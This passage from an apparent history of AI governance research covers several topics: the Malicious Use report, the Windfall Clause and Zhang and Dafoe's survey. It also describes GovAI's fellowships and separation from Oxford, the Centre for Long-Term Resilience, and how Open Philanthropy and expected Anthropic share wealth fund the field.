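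Brundage and colleagues predict that AI will make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks better aimed and harder to trace. One example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a personal message to a chosen victim. Personal messages work well, but each takes labour, so the fraudster must choose between fooling a high proportion of a few people and a low proportion of many. Software that can research victims and write the messages would let the fraudster fool a high proportion of many. The report applies the same analysis to physical attacks, such as swarms of small drones, and to political ones, such as faked videos and automated propaganda.

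"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommends that policymakers work with technical researchers and that AI researchers take misuse into account when they choose projects. It also recommends that both groups adopt good practices from computer security and involve more kinds of expert. Its most contentious suggestions are that researchers should consider assessing the risks of some work before they publish it, and that some systems might be available only under licence from a central provider. Bostrom had raised doubts about openness because of races between laboratories, whereas the concern here was crime and propaganda, which police forces could share.

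The report excludes many of the subjects that had led FHI to work on AI. Brundage and colleagues leave out accidents, mass unemployment and the "race to the bottom" on safety (for which they cite the FHI race model), and they mention superhuman AI only in passing. The people who worked on the report were close to the AI safety camp, but its subject matter would have suited a security think tank.

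### The Windfall Clause

In discussing ideal governance, the agenda suggested that it might be easier to agree on sharing wealth before anybody knows who will have it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a proposed contract, in which an AI company would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount would depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Like income tax, the clause would apply a higher rate to each successive slice of profit.

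O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they suppose gross world product to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company's profit is then about 1.9 per cent of world product, and it owes $488.12 billion:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world product | Profit in the slice | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
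| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |

That is just under a tenth of the profit. The expected cost when the company signs is far lower, because the windfall is distant and will probably never come. O'Keefe and colleagues put that cost at $649 million in 2019, assuming a 1 per cent chance of such profits, payments that then continue for ever, and a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year. (A rate of exactly 10 per cent gives closer to $1 billion, so they probably used one nearer 11.) Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in cash that year alone, by the same measure.

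The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors have to act in their company's interests and courts judge a decision by how it looked at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay at a company then valued at $100 million, but nobody in 2005 could have known what the options would be worth.

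O'Keefe and colleagues answer two objections. Some people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that the clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and that it could send money abroad, which most taxes don't. Others expect companies to evade the clause, and a company with profits approaching 2 per cent of world output could afford a long lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer careful drafting and monitoring as a partial answer, but admit that the clause alone probably can't stop a company determined to break its word.

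The paper's stated purposes are to cushion unemployment, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone. None of them depends on the interests of future generations. The premise that a single company might one day earn so much ties the proposal to FHI. Later researchers treated the idea as one option in ordinary debates about distribution. *Democratising AI* (2023), which Dafoe co-wrote, presents it as a middle way of sharing AI profits.

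### What Americans thought

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported one of the first broad surveys of American opinion on AI and its governance. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the adult population. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, funded the work.

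After reading a short explanation of AI, 41 per cent of respondents supported its development and 22 per cent opposed it. Support was much higher among graduates (57 per cent) than among people with no more than a high-school education (29 per cent), and higher among men (47 per cent) than women (35 per cent). Eighty-two per cent of respondents agreed that AI and robots need careful management, and 6 per cent disagreed. Advocates of regulation should be careful with this number, since the question mentions no law or cost and is hard to disagree with.

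Respondents rated all thirteen governance problems on Zhang and Dafoe's list as important. The four they rated highest on likelihood and importance combined were surveillance that violates civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks and data privacy. Respondents trusted university researchers most to develop and manage AI, and Facebook least. Fifty per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, followed by 49 per cent for the US military.

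Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent put the chance of such machines by 2028 at 54 per cent. The AI researchers whom Dafoe and others had surveyed in 2016 put it at about 10 per cent for the following decade, though they were asked about a more demanding standard. More Americans expected the machines to do harm than good. Twenty-two per cent chose "on balance bad" and another 12 per cent chose "extremely bad", which the question linked to possible human extinction, while 21 and 5 per cent chose the two favourable answers.

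A substantial minority already shared the fear that had motivated FHI. In one experiment, Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity and then asked about military spending on AI and cooperation with China. The message did not change their views, but an explanation of the dangers of an arms race slightly reduced support for military spending. The agenda had called for ways to convey the "existential dangers" of rivalry, and the results suggested that practical arguments might work better.

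### Near-term and long-term concerns

These projects brought the Oxford group into areas that AI ethics researchers already studied. Researchers in its wider network wrote two papers that sought to reconcile the two groups. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge argued that it was a mistake for researchers to split into near-term and long-term camps. They reasoned that methods that make today's systems more reliable and easier to understand may help with later ones, and that the rules and habits of cooperation governments adopt now will shape what they can do afterwards.

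Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of the Cambridge centre went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that the two labels conflate four questions: whether a researcher studies present or future AI capabilities, whether the impacts are immediate or long-lasting, how certain or speculative they are, and how extreme they are. Facial recognition, for example, is a near-term technology, but its effects would be long-term if it helped a dictatorship last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers who stated their position on each question would find more chances to collaborate and notice subjects that both camps neglect. In the month before the paper's conference, Prunkl and Dafoe gave a joint talk in a University of Oxford seminar series on ethics in AI, which the university recorded as *AI Governance and Ethics*.

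Prunkl and Whittlestone argue in part against the idea of a bridge, which assumes there are two sides to connect. Both proposals also have the problem that the ethics camp complained partly about money and attention, and a better vocabulary doesn't create more of either.

Near-term and long-term research can share a topic without having equal standing. Dafoe's agenda describes many near-term security problems as "lite" versions of later ones, and recommends working on them to the extent that the problems or their solutions are similar. By that reasoning, a case of hiring discrimination that teaches nothing about advanced AI would not be included, however badly it hurt the applicants.

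### Research as a product and as a way to build a field

Dafoe (2020) wrote *AI Governance* for longtermists and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He argues that many of them view AI too narrowly, tending to picture one superintelligent agent that escapes control. He asks them also to consider a world of many interacting AI systems, and one in which AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, which no single actor could have prevented. AI might likewise raise the risk of nuclear war or entrench tyranny even if nobody misuses it or makes a mistake.

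If so, longtermists would need economists, lawyers and experts on nuclear deterrence, because helping the leading laboratory behave well isn't enough. Dafoe urges longtermists to build a "Metropolis" with roads to other disciplines instead of an "Island". He acknowledges that once a field gives some weight to almost every problem, it becomes harder to decide what to work on.

Dafoe then argues in the essay that research does good if it has supplied something useful by the time a chief executive, a general or a head of state makes an important decision. On what he calls the product model, the useful thing is a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model because its value lies in the vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from researchers learning the subject, gaining authority and contacts, training their juniors and attracting experts from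 elsewhere. Dafoe estimates that these benefits make up about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research. For technical AI safety, he thinks the written product accounts for a larger share of the value, but still less than half.

His main example is the international control of AI. He predicts that any blueprint drawn up many years ahead is almost certain to fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of the people involved, none of which Wells could have planned for. It would have helped to have a supply of experts who understood the problem, could adapt to circumstances and had the trust of those in power.

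Dafoe adds that researchers should still try to write good papers, because that is how they acquire competence and a reputation. This makes the model hard to test, since a paper that nobody uses can count as a success if its author learned something. Dafoe also gives no method for the figure of 80 per cent. Some of the benefits he lists would look different to an outsider. One is giving prestige to people with "thoughtful perspectives on long-term risks from AI", and an ethics researcher could fairly ask who decides which perspectives are thoughtful.

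GovAI says its work on "cooperative AI", which studies how to design machines that help people and one another to cooperate, had a benefit beyond the papers because it led to the creation of a $15 million philanthropic foundation. 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers charity that broadcast Dafoe's interviews, names Dafoe among the foundation's founders. GovAI also lists as an achievement the alumni who have gone on to governments, think tanks and AI companies, as Dafoe did when he joined DeepMind. A good researcher's departure is a loss to the group on the product model, but such departures are much of the reason to fund it on the field-building model.

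## How philanthropy and fellowships built the field, 2015 to 2026

Training researchers costs money long before it yields useful research, and in AI governance a few philanthropic funders provided much of that money. The most important was Open Philanthropy, which announced in 2025 that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving. It began funding work on AI risk in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

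### From a grantmaker's judgement to a first job

Open Philanthropy chose causes by the standard effective altruist tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. AI risk rated highly on the first two. Coefficient Giving attributes the neglect to competition between companies, which gain quickly from more capable systems while the risks fall largely on other people.

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early grants felt highly speculative because there were few people to fund and little agreement on what they should do. Open Philanthropy therefore spent most of the money on training programmes and new research centres, and left them free to try different approaches.

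80,000 Hours introduced graduates to the subject through guides to careers in AI policy, with separate advice on Washington and on China. A political scientist persuaded by one of these guides could take a fellowship as her first job in the field. It paid her for a few months and gave her a supervisor, a research project, contacts and a credential that employers in the field recognised. Some people stayed where they had trained, and GovAI has kept several of its visiting scholars as permanent researchers.

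Berger's best example of growth comes from technical research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for work on AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 scholars at a time and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. By its own count, over 80 per cent of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

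### Paying for people while the goals were unclear

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, explained to fellow longtermists why he struggled to spend money as fast as he wanted. Funders can promote a good outcome from transformative AI only by paying for work on intermediate goals, such as a treaty or a licensing law, and they need some reason to think each goal would help.

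Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little agreement on which were even better than nothing. For example, they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, which determines whether a law that delays new systems is valuable or harmful. He suspected that they agreed less than people in the field had a few years earlier, perhaps because the field now had more experienced people to disagree.

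Without strategic clarity, he favoured spending that would be useful under many different answers to the strategic questions: research into how AI might develop, work on a few goals that already seemed clearly good (such as better ways to establish that a complex system is safe), and training people. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an earlier account for a general audience, gives much the same priorities and cites GovAI as an example of the research.

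Muehlhauser's advice to individuals followed the same reasoning. He expected an "AI crunch time", a period in which security and technology officials in a few countries, AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps some chipmakers would make the decisions that mattered most. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between 2 and 15 years. Until then, a longtermist could build credibility in these governments and companies, and decide what to push for once more was known.

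Uncertainty about policy gave funders a reason to recruit from within the movement. A funder who knows that a licensing law would help can pay any competent lawyer to draft it, but one who doesn't know is paying for judgement, and has a reason to prefer people who share its aims. Muehlhauser wrote that more clarity would let Open Philanthropy fund more people "whether they are sympathetic to longtermism or not".

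The movement could not supply many recruits. Muehlhauser guessed that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world. He started from an estimate of 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which about 40 per cent put the long-term future first, which gives about 2,600. Largely because there were so few longtermists, the great majority of his grants had gone to work by people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy with longtermism. He still chose the projects for their value to the long-term future.

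One reader objected that, from what they had seen, hardly anybody had tried ordinary planning tools, such as listing plausible goals, working through scenarios or running exercises in which officials respond to an imagined crisis. If that was right, the field lacked clarity partly because its researchers had not looked very hard for it. But Muehlhauser had already warned that several people, himself included, had tried for several years to find clarity without much success.

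Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who surveyed the field in 2022, came to a similar conclusion. He described a small pool of researchers at a handful of institutions, many of whom didn't know what the others were working on or why. In his view, strategic clarity requires a detailed account of the problem, a list of options, and a theory of how some of them lead to success. Researchers had made progress on all three, but no large part of the community agreed on one view.

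Maas also asked whether clarity was what the field most needed. He distinguished it from strategic consensus, where almost everyone shares one plan, and from strategic coherence, where groups' plans may differ but don't undermine each other. Suppose one institute campaigns to slow every leading AI company, and another helps the most careful company stay ahead. Each has a clear plan, but if the first succeeds, it could ruin the second's plan. Maas thought a portfolio of rival plans might serve the field better than agreement, as long as the groups didn't undermine each other in this way.

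His account supports Muehlhauser's premise but weakens the conclusion Muehlhauser drew from it. If rival plans are acceptable, a funder can back several of them before learning which is right. Muehlhauser partly shared this view, since he didn't require experts to agree before Open Philanthropy spent large sums on a goal, but he took their disagreement as a sign that nobody yet understood the problem well enough. Both men belonged to the community they were describing, so their agreement about its uncertainty is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be.

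### About sixty people in January 2022

Sam Clarke, a researcher who wrote an overview of longtermist AI governance in January 2022, guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. He arranged their work on a spectrum, from the choice of goals to the execution of policy:

| Kind of work | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy research | High-level goals | Estimating the brain's computing power, to help forecast transformative AI |
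| Tactics research | Plans for reaching a goal | The Windfall Clause |
| Policy development | Proposals precise enough for an official to use | A scheme for governments to monitor AI development |
| Advocacy | Support from the people who can adopt a proposal | A British think tank's call to keep AI out of nuclear command systems |
| Implementation | Working rules | Civil servants or company staff putting a policy into practice |

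Field-building sat outside the spectrum because it brought in more people for all of these tasks. Clarke thought ideas should move in both directions along it. A strategist who never speaks to a civil servant may settle on a goal that no government would adopt, and a small loophole can make a good regulation useless.

Clarke also described regional hubs. Researchers around San Francisco worried most about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and were closest to Silicon Valley culture. Those in Washington focused on American policy and had absorbed the city's habits. The British hub, which included FHI, GovAI, DeepMind and the Cambridge existential-risk centre, considered a wider range of dangers. He listed the European Union, which was drafting its AI law, and China as other places to work.

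The figure of 60 is a guess about people's motives, and adding up the staff of the organisations Clarke named would not produce it. Clarke agreed with a reader that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre on his list, approached AI as longtermists, and that DeepMind and OpenAI had more longtermists, though still a minority.

The nearest comparison for 2025 is the staff of one organisation, GovAI. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and 30 at the end. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 40 by the end of 2025, with six more people due to start in January. GovAI alone had thus reached two-thirds of Clarke's estimate for the whole field. But that figure covers all full-time employees, including recruiters and an office manager, whatever their reasons for working there. The research team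 had 17 members. The two counts cover different groups, so they can't give a growth rate for the field, but they make it very likely that the field grew.

### GovAI's fellowships

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship, in which newcomers carry out a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who already work in the field. Competition for places rose abruptly in 2024:

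| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 74 or 81 | 243 or 222 |

GovAI reported 36 fellows in 2024, a 50 per cent increase, which implies 24 the year before. Its report has two figures for 2025, 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The chapter also gives the increase as 125 per cent, which matches 81 exactly. GovAI ran three cohorts that year, up from two, including its first in Washington.

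Applying takes little effort, so not all 18,000 applications came from serious candidates. But GovAI did notice more applicants who were mid-career or later and wanted to move over from neighbouring fields. In 2018 Dafoe was still telling newcomers to send an email, and by 2024 GovAI was rejecting more than 99 per cent of applicants.

A year after they finish, about 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance, at places such as governments, think tanks and AI companies. If that rate holds for the 81 fellows of 2025, the programme will have supplied about 49 people from that year alone, not far short of Clarke's estimate for the entire field, though some of them would have entered the field anyway.

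GovAI asked its alumni how much difference the fellowship had made. The average respondent thought it had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50 per cent. Former fellows are poorly placed to judge this, because they can't observe the careers they would otherwise have had, and gratitude may bias their answers. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more convincing, and with 269 applications for each place, many of those rejected must have been strong candidates.

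GovAI also took 15 research scholars for one-year visits in 2025, and 16 people completed its part-time remote course on AI policy. It planned around 100 fellowships for 2026, including a track for people who want to work in communications, operations or fundraising. Other programs train people for the same job market, including the Horizon fellowships, which place technical experts in congressional offices and federal agencies.

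### Who paid

Open Philanthropy supported GovAI and two newer think tanks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London works on extreme risks, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studies AI standards, compute governance and international governance. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has supplied most of the money, so the two names in the table below refer to one source of funds. The latest entries come from Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support 2024* (2024) and *GovAI General Support November 2024* (2024), and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025).

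| Recipient | Date | Sum | Purpose and terms | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | May 2020 | $450,000 | Visits by three researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Research and training, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support, including a later increase | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
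| GovAI | November 2024 | $400,000 | General support, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| CLTR | Undated | £4,000,000 | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $2,916,898 | Salaries and running costs | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and running costs | Open Philanthropy |

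The GovAI grants in the table total $11,687,600, but the true figure is higher. The funder's June 2025 entry refers to another grant that May. Longterm Wiki reproduces the funder's notes in two entries, *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*, which adds $600,000 over three years, and *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, which adds $2,995,207. The site flags both entries as needing checking, so they are less certain than the rest.

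Open Philanthropy also promised to match, pound for pound, up to £3 million that CLTR raised from other donors. A matching offer encourages a charity to seek other supporters, but it doesn't quickly make it independent. If CLTR raised the full £3 million elsewhere, Open Philanthropy would still provide £7 million of the resulting £10 million.

GovAI's annual reports give its spending but not its income, so its dependence on Open Philanthropy can only be estimated. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy awarded it $2.9 million that autumn, according to the funder's pages. Open Philanthropy had also increased its 2023 grant, which it listed as $1.5 million in March 2024 and $3 million in July. The autumn award and the $1.5 million increase together equal about 72 per cent of GovAI's spending for the year, though some of the money was for later years.

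GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million. The June grant equals 24 per cent of that, and adding the February grants listed by Longterm Wiki brings the share to 49 per cent, not counting the May grant. GovAI names other donors for the two years, including Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Waking Up Foundation, but does not say how much each gave. Open Philanthropy was very probably its largest supporter and may well have provided more than half of its income.

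### Whether one large funder narrows a field

A dominant funder can narrow a field without giving orders, because researchers propose the work they know it will fund. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals excludes work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks, so a scholar who studies how landlords use algorithms to screen tenants would have to seek funding elsewhere. Any foundation may choose its subject, but if no other foundation of similar size funds AI governance, Coefficient Giving's choice helps determine what the field studies.

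According to the same call, applicants will probably have a better chance if they are familiar with the thinking behind the grants. Effective altruists are likely to know that thinking already, and to hear about the money. *Request for Proposals*, a notice on the movement's main website, advertised the call, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

Open Philanthropy and its grantees have also shared people. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of GovAI's 2020 grant by combining its members' judgements. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, served on GovAI's board for about three years, until 2024. Having a funder's employee on the board can help catch problems early, but it also makes it harder for staff to tell the funder that its strategy is mistaken.

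Muehlhauser's own premise strengthens the objection. If nobody knows which goals are worth pursuing, it is risky to let one organisation's best guess direct most of the research, because a wrong guess would misdirect most of the field. Several independent funders with different guesses would provide the portfolio that Maas had in mind.

In his letter, Berger warns his staff against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He says Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets across many possible futures. The organization also tells applicants that it expects many strong candidates to disagree with most of its AI staff, who disagree with each other.

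The list of grantees gives this reply some support. Open Philanthropy paid $636,000 for AI governance work at the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, and gave $2,023,322 to the Wilson Center, a long-established Washington institution, to teach congressional staff and other policymakers about AI. Neither is an effective altruist organisation. GovAI's researchers have also published on subjects not closely related to human extinction, such as the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and whether AI makes lawyers more productive.

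These replies are stronger against the charge that the funder demands agreement with its philosophy than against the charge that it limits what researchers study. A think tank can reject longtermism and still get a grant, but its project has to bear on catastrophic risk. Any narrowing is hard to measure, because the evidence would be research that nobody did for lack of funding.

In its report for 2024, GovAI said that it relied on a relatively small number of donors and planned to hire a professional fundraiser to find more. Counting donors can overstate how independent they are of one another. For example, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving and appears in both of GovAI's donor lists, received early support for its own running costs from Open Philanthropy.

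### A new name and more donors

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name*, it acknowledged that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, and that outsiders saw the two as the same. Under the new name, it turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join, and offered advice to anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year.

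Coefficient Giving has raised more from outside donors, but this has so far had limited relevance to AI governance. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, about double the previous year's amount. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health. Good Ventures was therefore probably still paying for most of the AI grants.

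Those grants included $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Berger warned that total spending on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff had limited time and could do more good in the long run by helping to start organisations that could use larger sums later.

Other funders have expanded too. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced a full-time team to make AI grants at EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists. The team's head had previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation, Astralis. With more funders, rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, but funders who recruit from the same circle may well reject the same applications.

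### Money from AI shares

The largest new source of money may be the AI companies themselves. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), and the movement favours AI safety as a cause. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the expected gifts by who controls them:

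- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company matches these gifts, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer ones. The matching shares could be worth about $53 billion. Both estimates assume a share price of $95.
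- The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their personal holdings, or $112 billion at the listing price of $83.

None of this money is earmarked for AI governance, and the sums depend on a volatile share price. The company's fund and the employees' scheme together were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion a few days later, at $87.64. The founders' promise is weaker still, since Anthropic describes it in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients.

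Even a small fraction of the $144 billion would transform the field. One-tenth of one per cent is $144 million, about twelve times what GovAI spent in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Berger doesn't expect to control most of this money. Pollard quotes him in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) as saying that there is plenty of room for other organisations and that his own won't be "overwhelmingly dominant".

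This would make the field less dependent on one funder but create another problem. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. If an institute persuaded governments to delay the release of new models and AI shares fell as a result, so would the gifts that would have paid for the institute's next project. Even honest researchers could feel this pressure, because they may find that donors are more interested in other topics.

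The difficulty is not entirely new, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. That removes the private gain, but the value of the stake still depends on how well the company does.

A donor can reduce the problem by selling the shares soon after giving them, since the recipient's budget then no longer depends on the price. It also matters who makes the decision, because a former Anthropic employee who gives through an independent fund has less influence over a researcher than a fund that Anthropic owns. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027.

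## New institutes in Oxford, London and Washington, 2019 to 2024

In 2018 the main research groups that longtermists had set up to study AI governance were at Oxford and Cambridge. A university gives a small group prestige and colleagues, but also controls whom the group can hire and how quickly it can spend its grants. Over the next five years, people from these groups and their funders set up institutes closer to governments. GovAI, the oldest of the groups, had not planned to leave Oxford when it did.

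### GovAI leaves the university

GovAI became independent in 2021 because its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as a university research centre depended on his position there. GovAI had already considered setting up a non-profit to support what it called "the longtermist AI governance community", partly because it expected much less administration. Most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway.

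At first GovAI planned to keep Dafoe as co-leader. A reader of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that he would be helping to run an institute that studied regulation while working for DeepMind, and that the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet (Google's parent company), depends partly on how governments regulate AI. GovAI replied that its policy work had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It also promised that people would step aside from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, such as ranking AI companies by how responsibly they behave.

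When GovAI relaunched as a non-profit, Ben Garfinkel, a member of the group since its Yale days, was acting director. Dafoe was president and had an advisory role. GovAI didn't say whether the change was related to the objection. The change reduced the conflict but didn't end it, because Dafoe also chaired the advisory board while he led DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance.

GovAI also decided not to accept donations from for-profit organisations. In the discussion of its funding, a reader suggested that it go further and require every board member's approval for money from outside effective altruism. Money from effective altruists would not have needed this approval. Somebody outside the movement might want the opposite rule, since a funder with a strong view about AI risk can also influence research.

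### Three years under a sponsor

Setting up a charity takes time, so when GovAI became independent it first operated under a fiscal sponsor, the charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). The sponsor held GovAI's money and legal responsibility for its work, while GovAI set its own agenda.

GovAI had legally moved from a university to a charity with effective altruism in its name. The trustees of this charity, its sponsor, had legal authority over GovAI. The project also had its own advisory board, whose members were Dafoe, the philosopher Toby Ord, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the technology executive Tasha McCauley. GovAI undertook to follow the board's recommendations, although they were not binding. It still worked in the same Oxford building as FHI and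 the Centre for Effective Altruism.

GovAI reported that the move gave it more freedom to hire, raise funds and start programmes. It raised $3.8 million in 2021 for the years ahead. At its relaunch it had eight core staff besides Garfinkel and Dafoe, and 18 affiliates, most of whom had jobs elsewhere. It planned a conference, research prizes and more work on policy.

According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the trustees decided in November 2023 to turn all the projects they sponsored into separate organisations. GovAI finished separating on 15 November 2024. It now consists of an American charity that controls a British non-profit company, each with its own board. After the separation, GovAI still depended on Open Philanthropy, which had provided most of its funding and most of Effective Ventures' funding.

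Dafoe and Cotra left when the advisory board became a formal board of directors. Ord, McCauley and Toner stayed, and GovAI added Jeffrey Ding, one of its early researchers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. GovAI considered dozens of candidates for the new seats, but all five directors came from institutions or projects it already had ties with. In April 2025, GovAI moved its office from Oxford to central London, nearer to the officials it advises.

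### Two former civil servants start a think tank

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in 2019 as Alpenglow. They had the government experience that FHI had lacked a few years earlier.

Mercer had trained as a lawyer and helped run a London public affairs consultancy, whose clients included the Gates Foundation, before he joined the Department for International Development. According to his CSER profile, he was head of external affairs there and also worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter in the secretary of state's office. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, including the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the others. According to her CSER profile, she also co-founded HIPE, which uses data and evidence to help civil servants have more impact in their careers. Its aim is similar to that of 80,000 Hours,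 but it is for people who already work in government.

CLTR's two founders set it up to connect policymakers with academics who study extreme risks. Both were also research affiliates at CSER, so they had links to academia as well as to Whitehall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money for work on existential risk, was an important early donor. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* also lists as a donor a private foundation whose main interests are impact investing and poorer countries, so CLTR had at least one large supporter with other priorities.

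### One network behind several names

In June 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, CLTR published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report on how the British government should prepare for the next disaster. *Future Proof* defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with a global reach, including both existential risks and lesser catastrophes, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity. The report focused on AI and biological threats because climate change and nuclear weapons already received much more attention from policymakers. This reasoning follows effective altruism's test of neglectedness.

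The three lead authors had eight contributors:

| Part of the report | Author | Affiliation in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author | Toby Ord | FHI |
| Lead author | Angus Mercer | CLTR; research affiliate at CSER |
| Lead author | Sophie Dannreuther | CLTR; research affiliate at CSER |
| Biosecurity | Cassidy Nelson | FHI; CLTR board |
| Biosecurity | Gregory Lewis | FHI |
| Biosecurity | Piers Millett | FHI |
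| AI | Jess Whittlestone | CSER |
| AI | Jade Leung | OpenAI; CLTR board |
| AI | Markus Anderljung | GovAI, then part of FHI |
| Risk management | Sam Hilton | Research affiliate at CSER |
| Research funding | Haydn Belfield | CSER |

Five of the eleven worked at FHI, if GovAI counts as part of it. Four had ties to two organisations each. CLTR's founders were affiliates at Cambridge, and Nelson and Leung sat on CLTR's board. GovAI listed the AI chapter among its 2021 publications, and CSER put *Future Proof* on its website. Adding up the institutes' publication lists could therefore count the same work three times.

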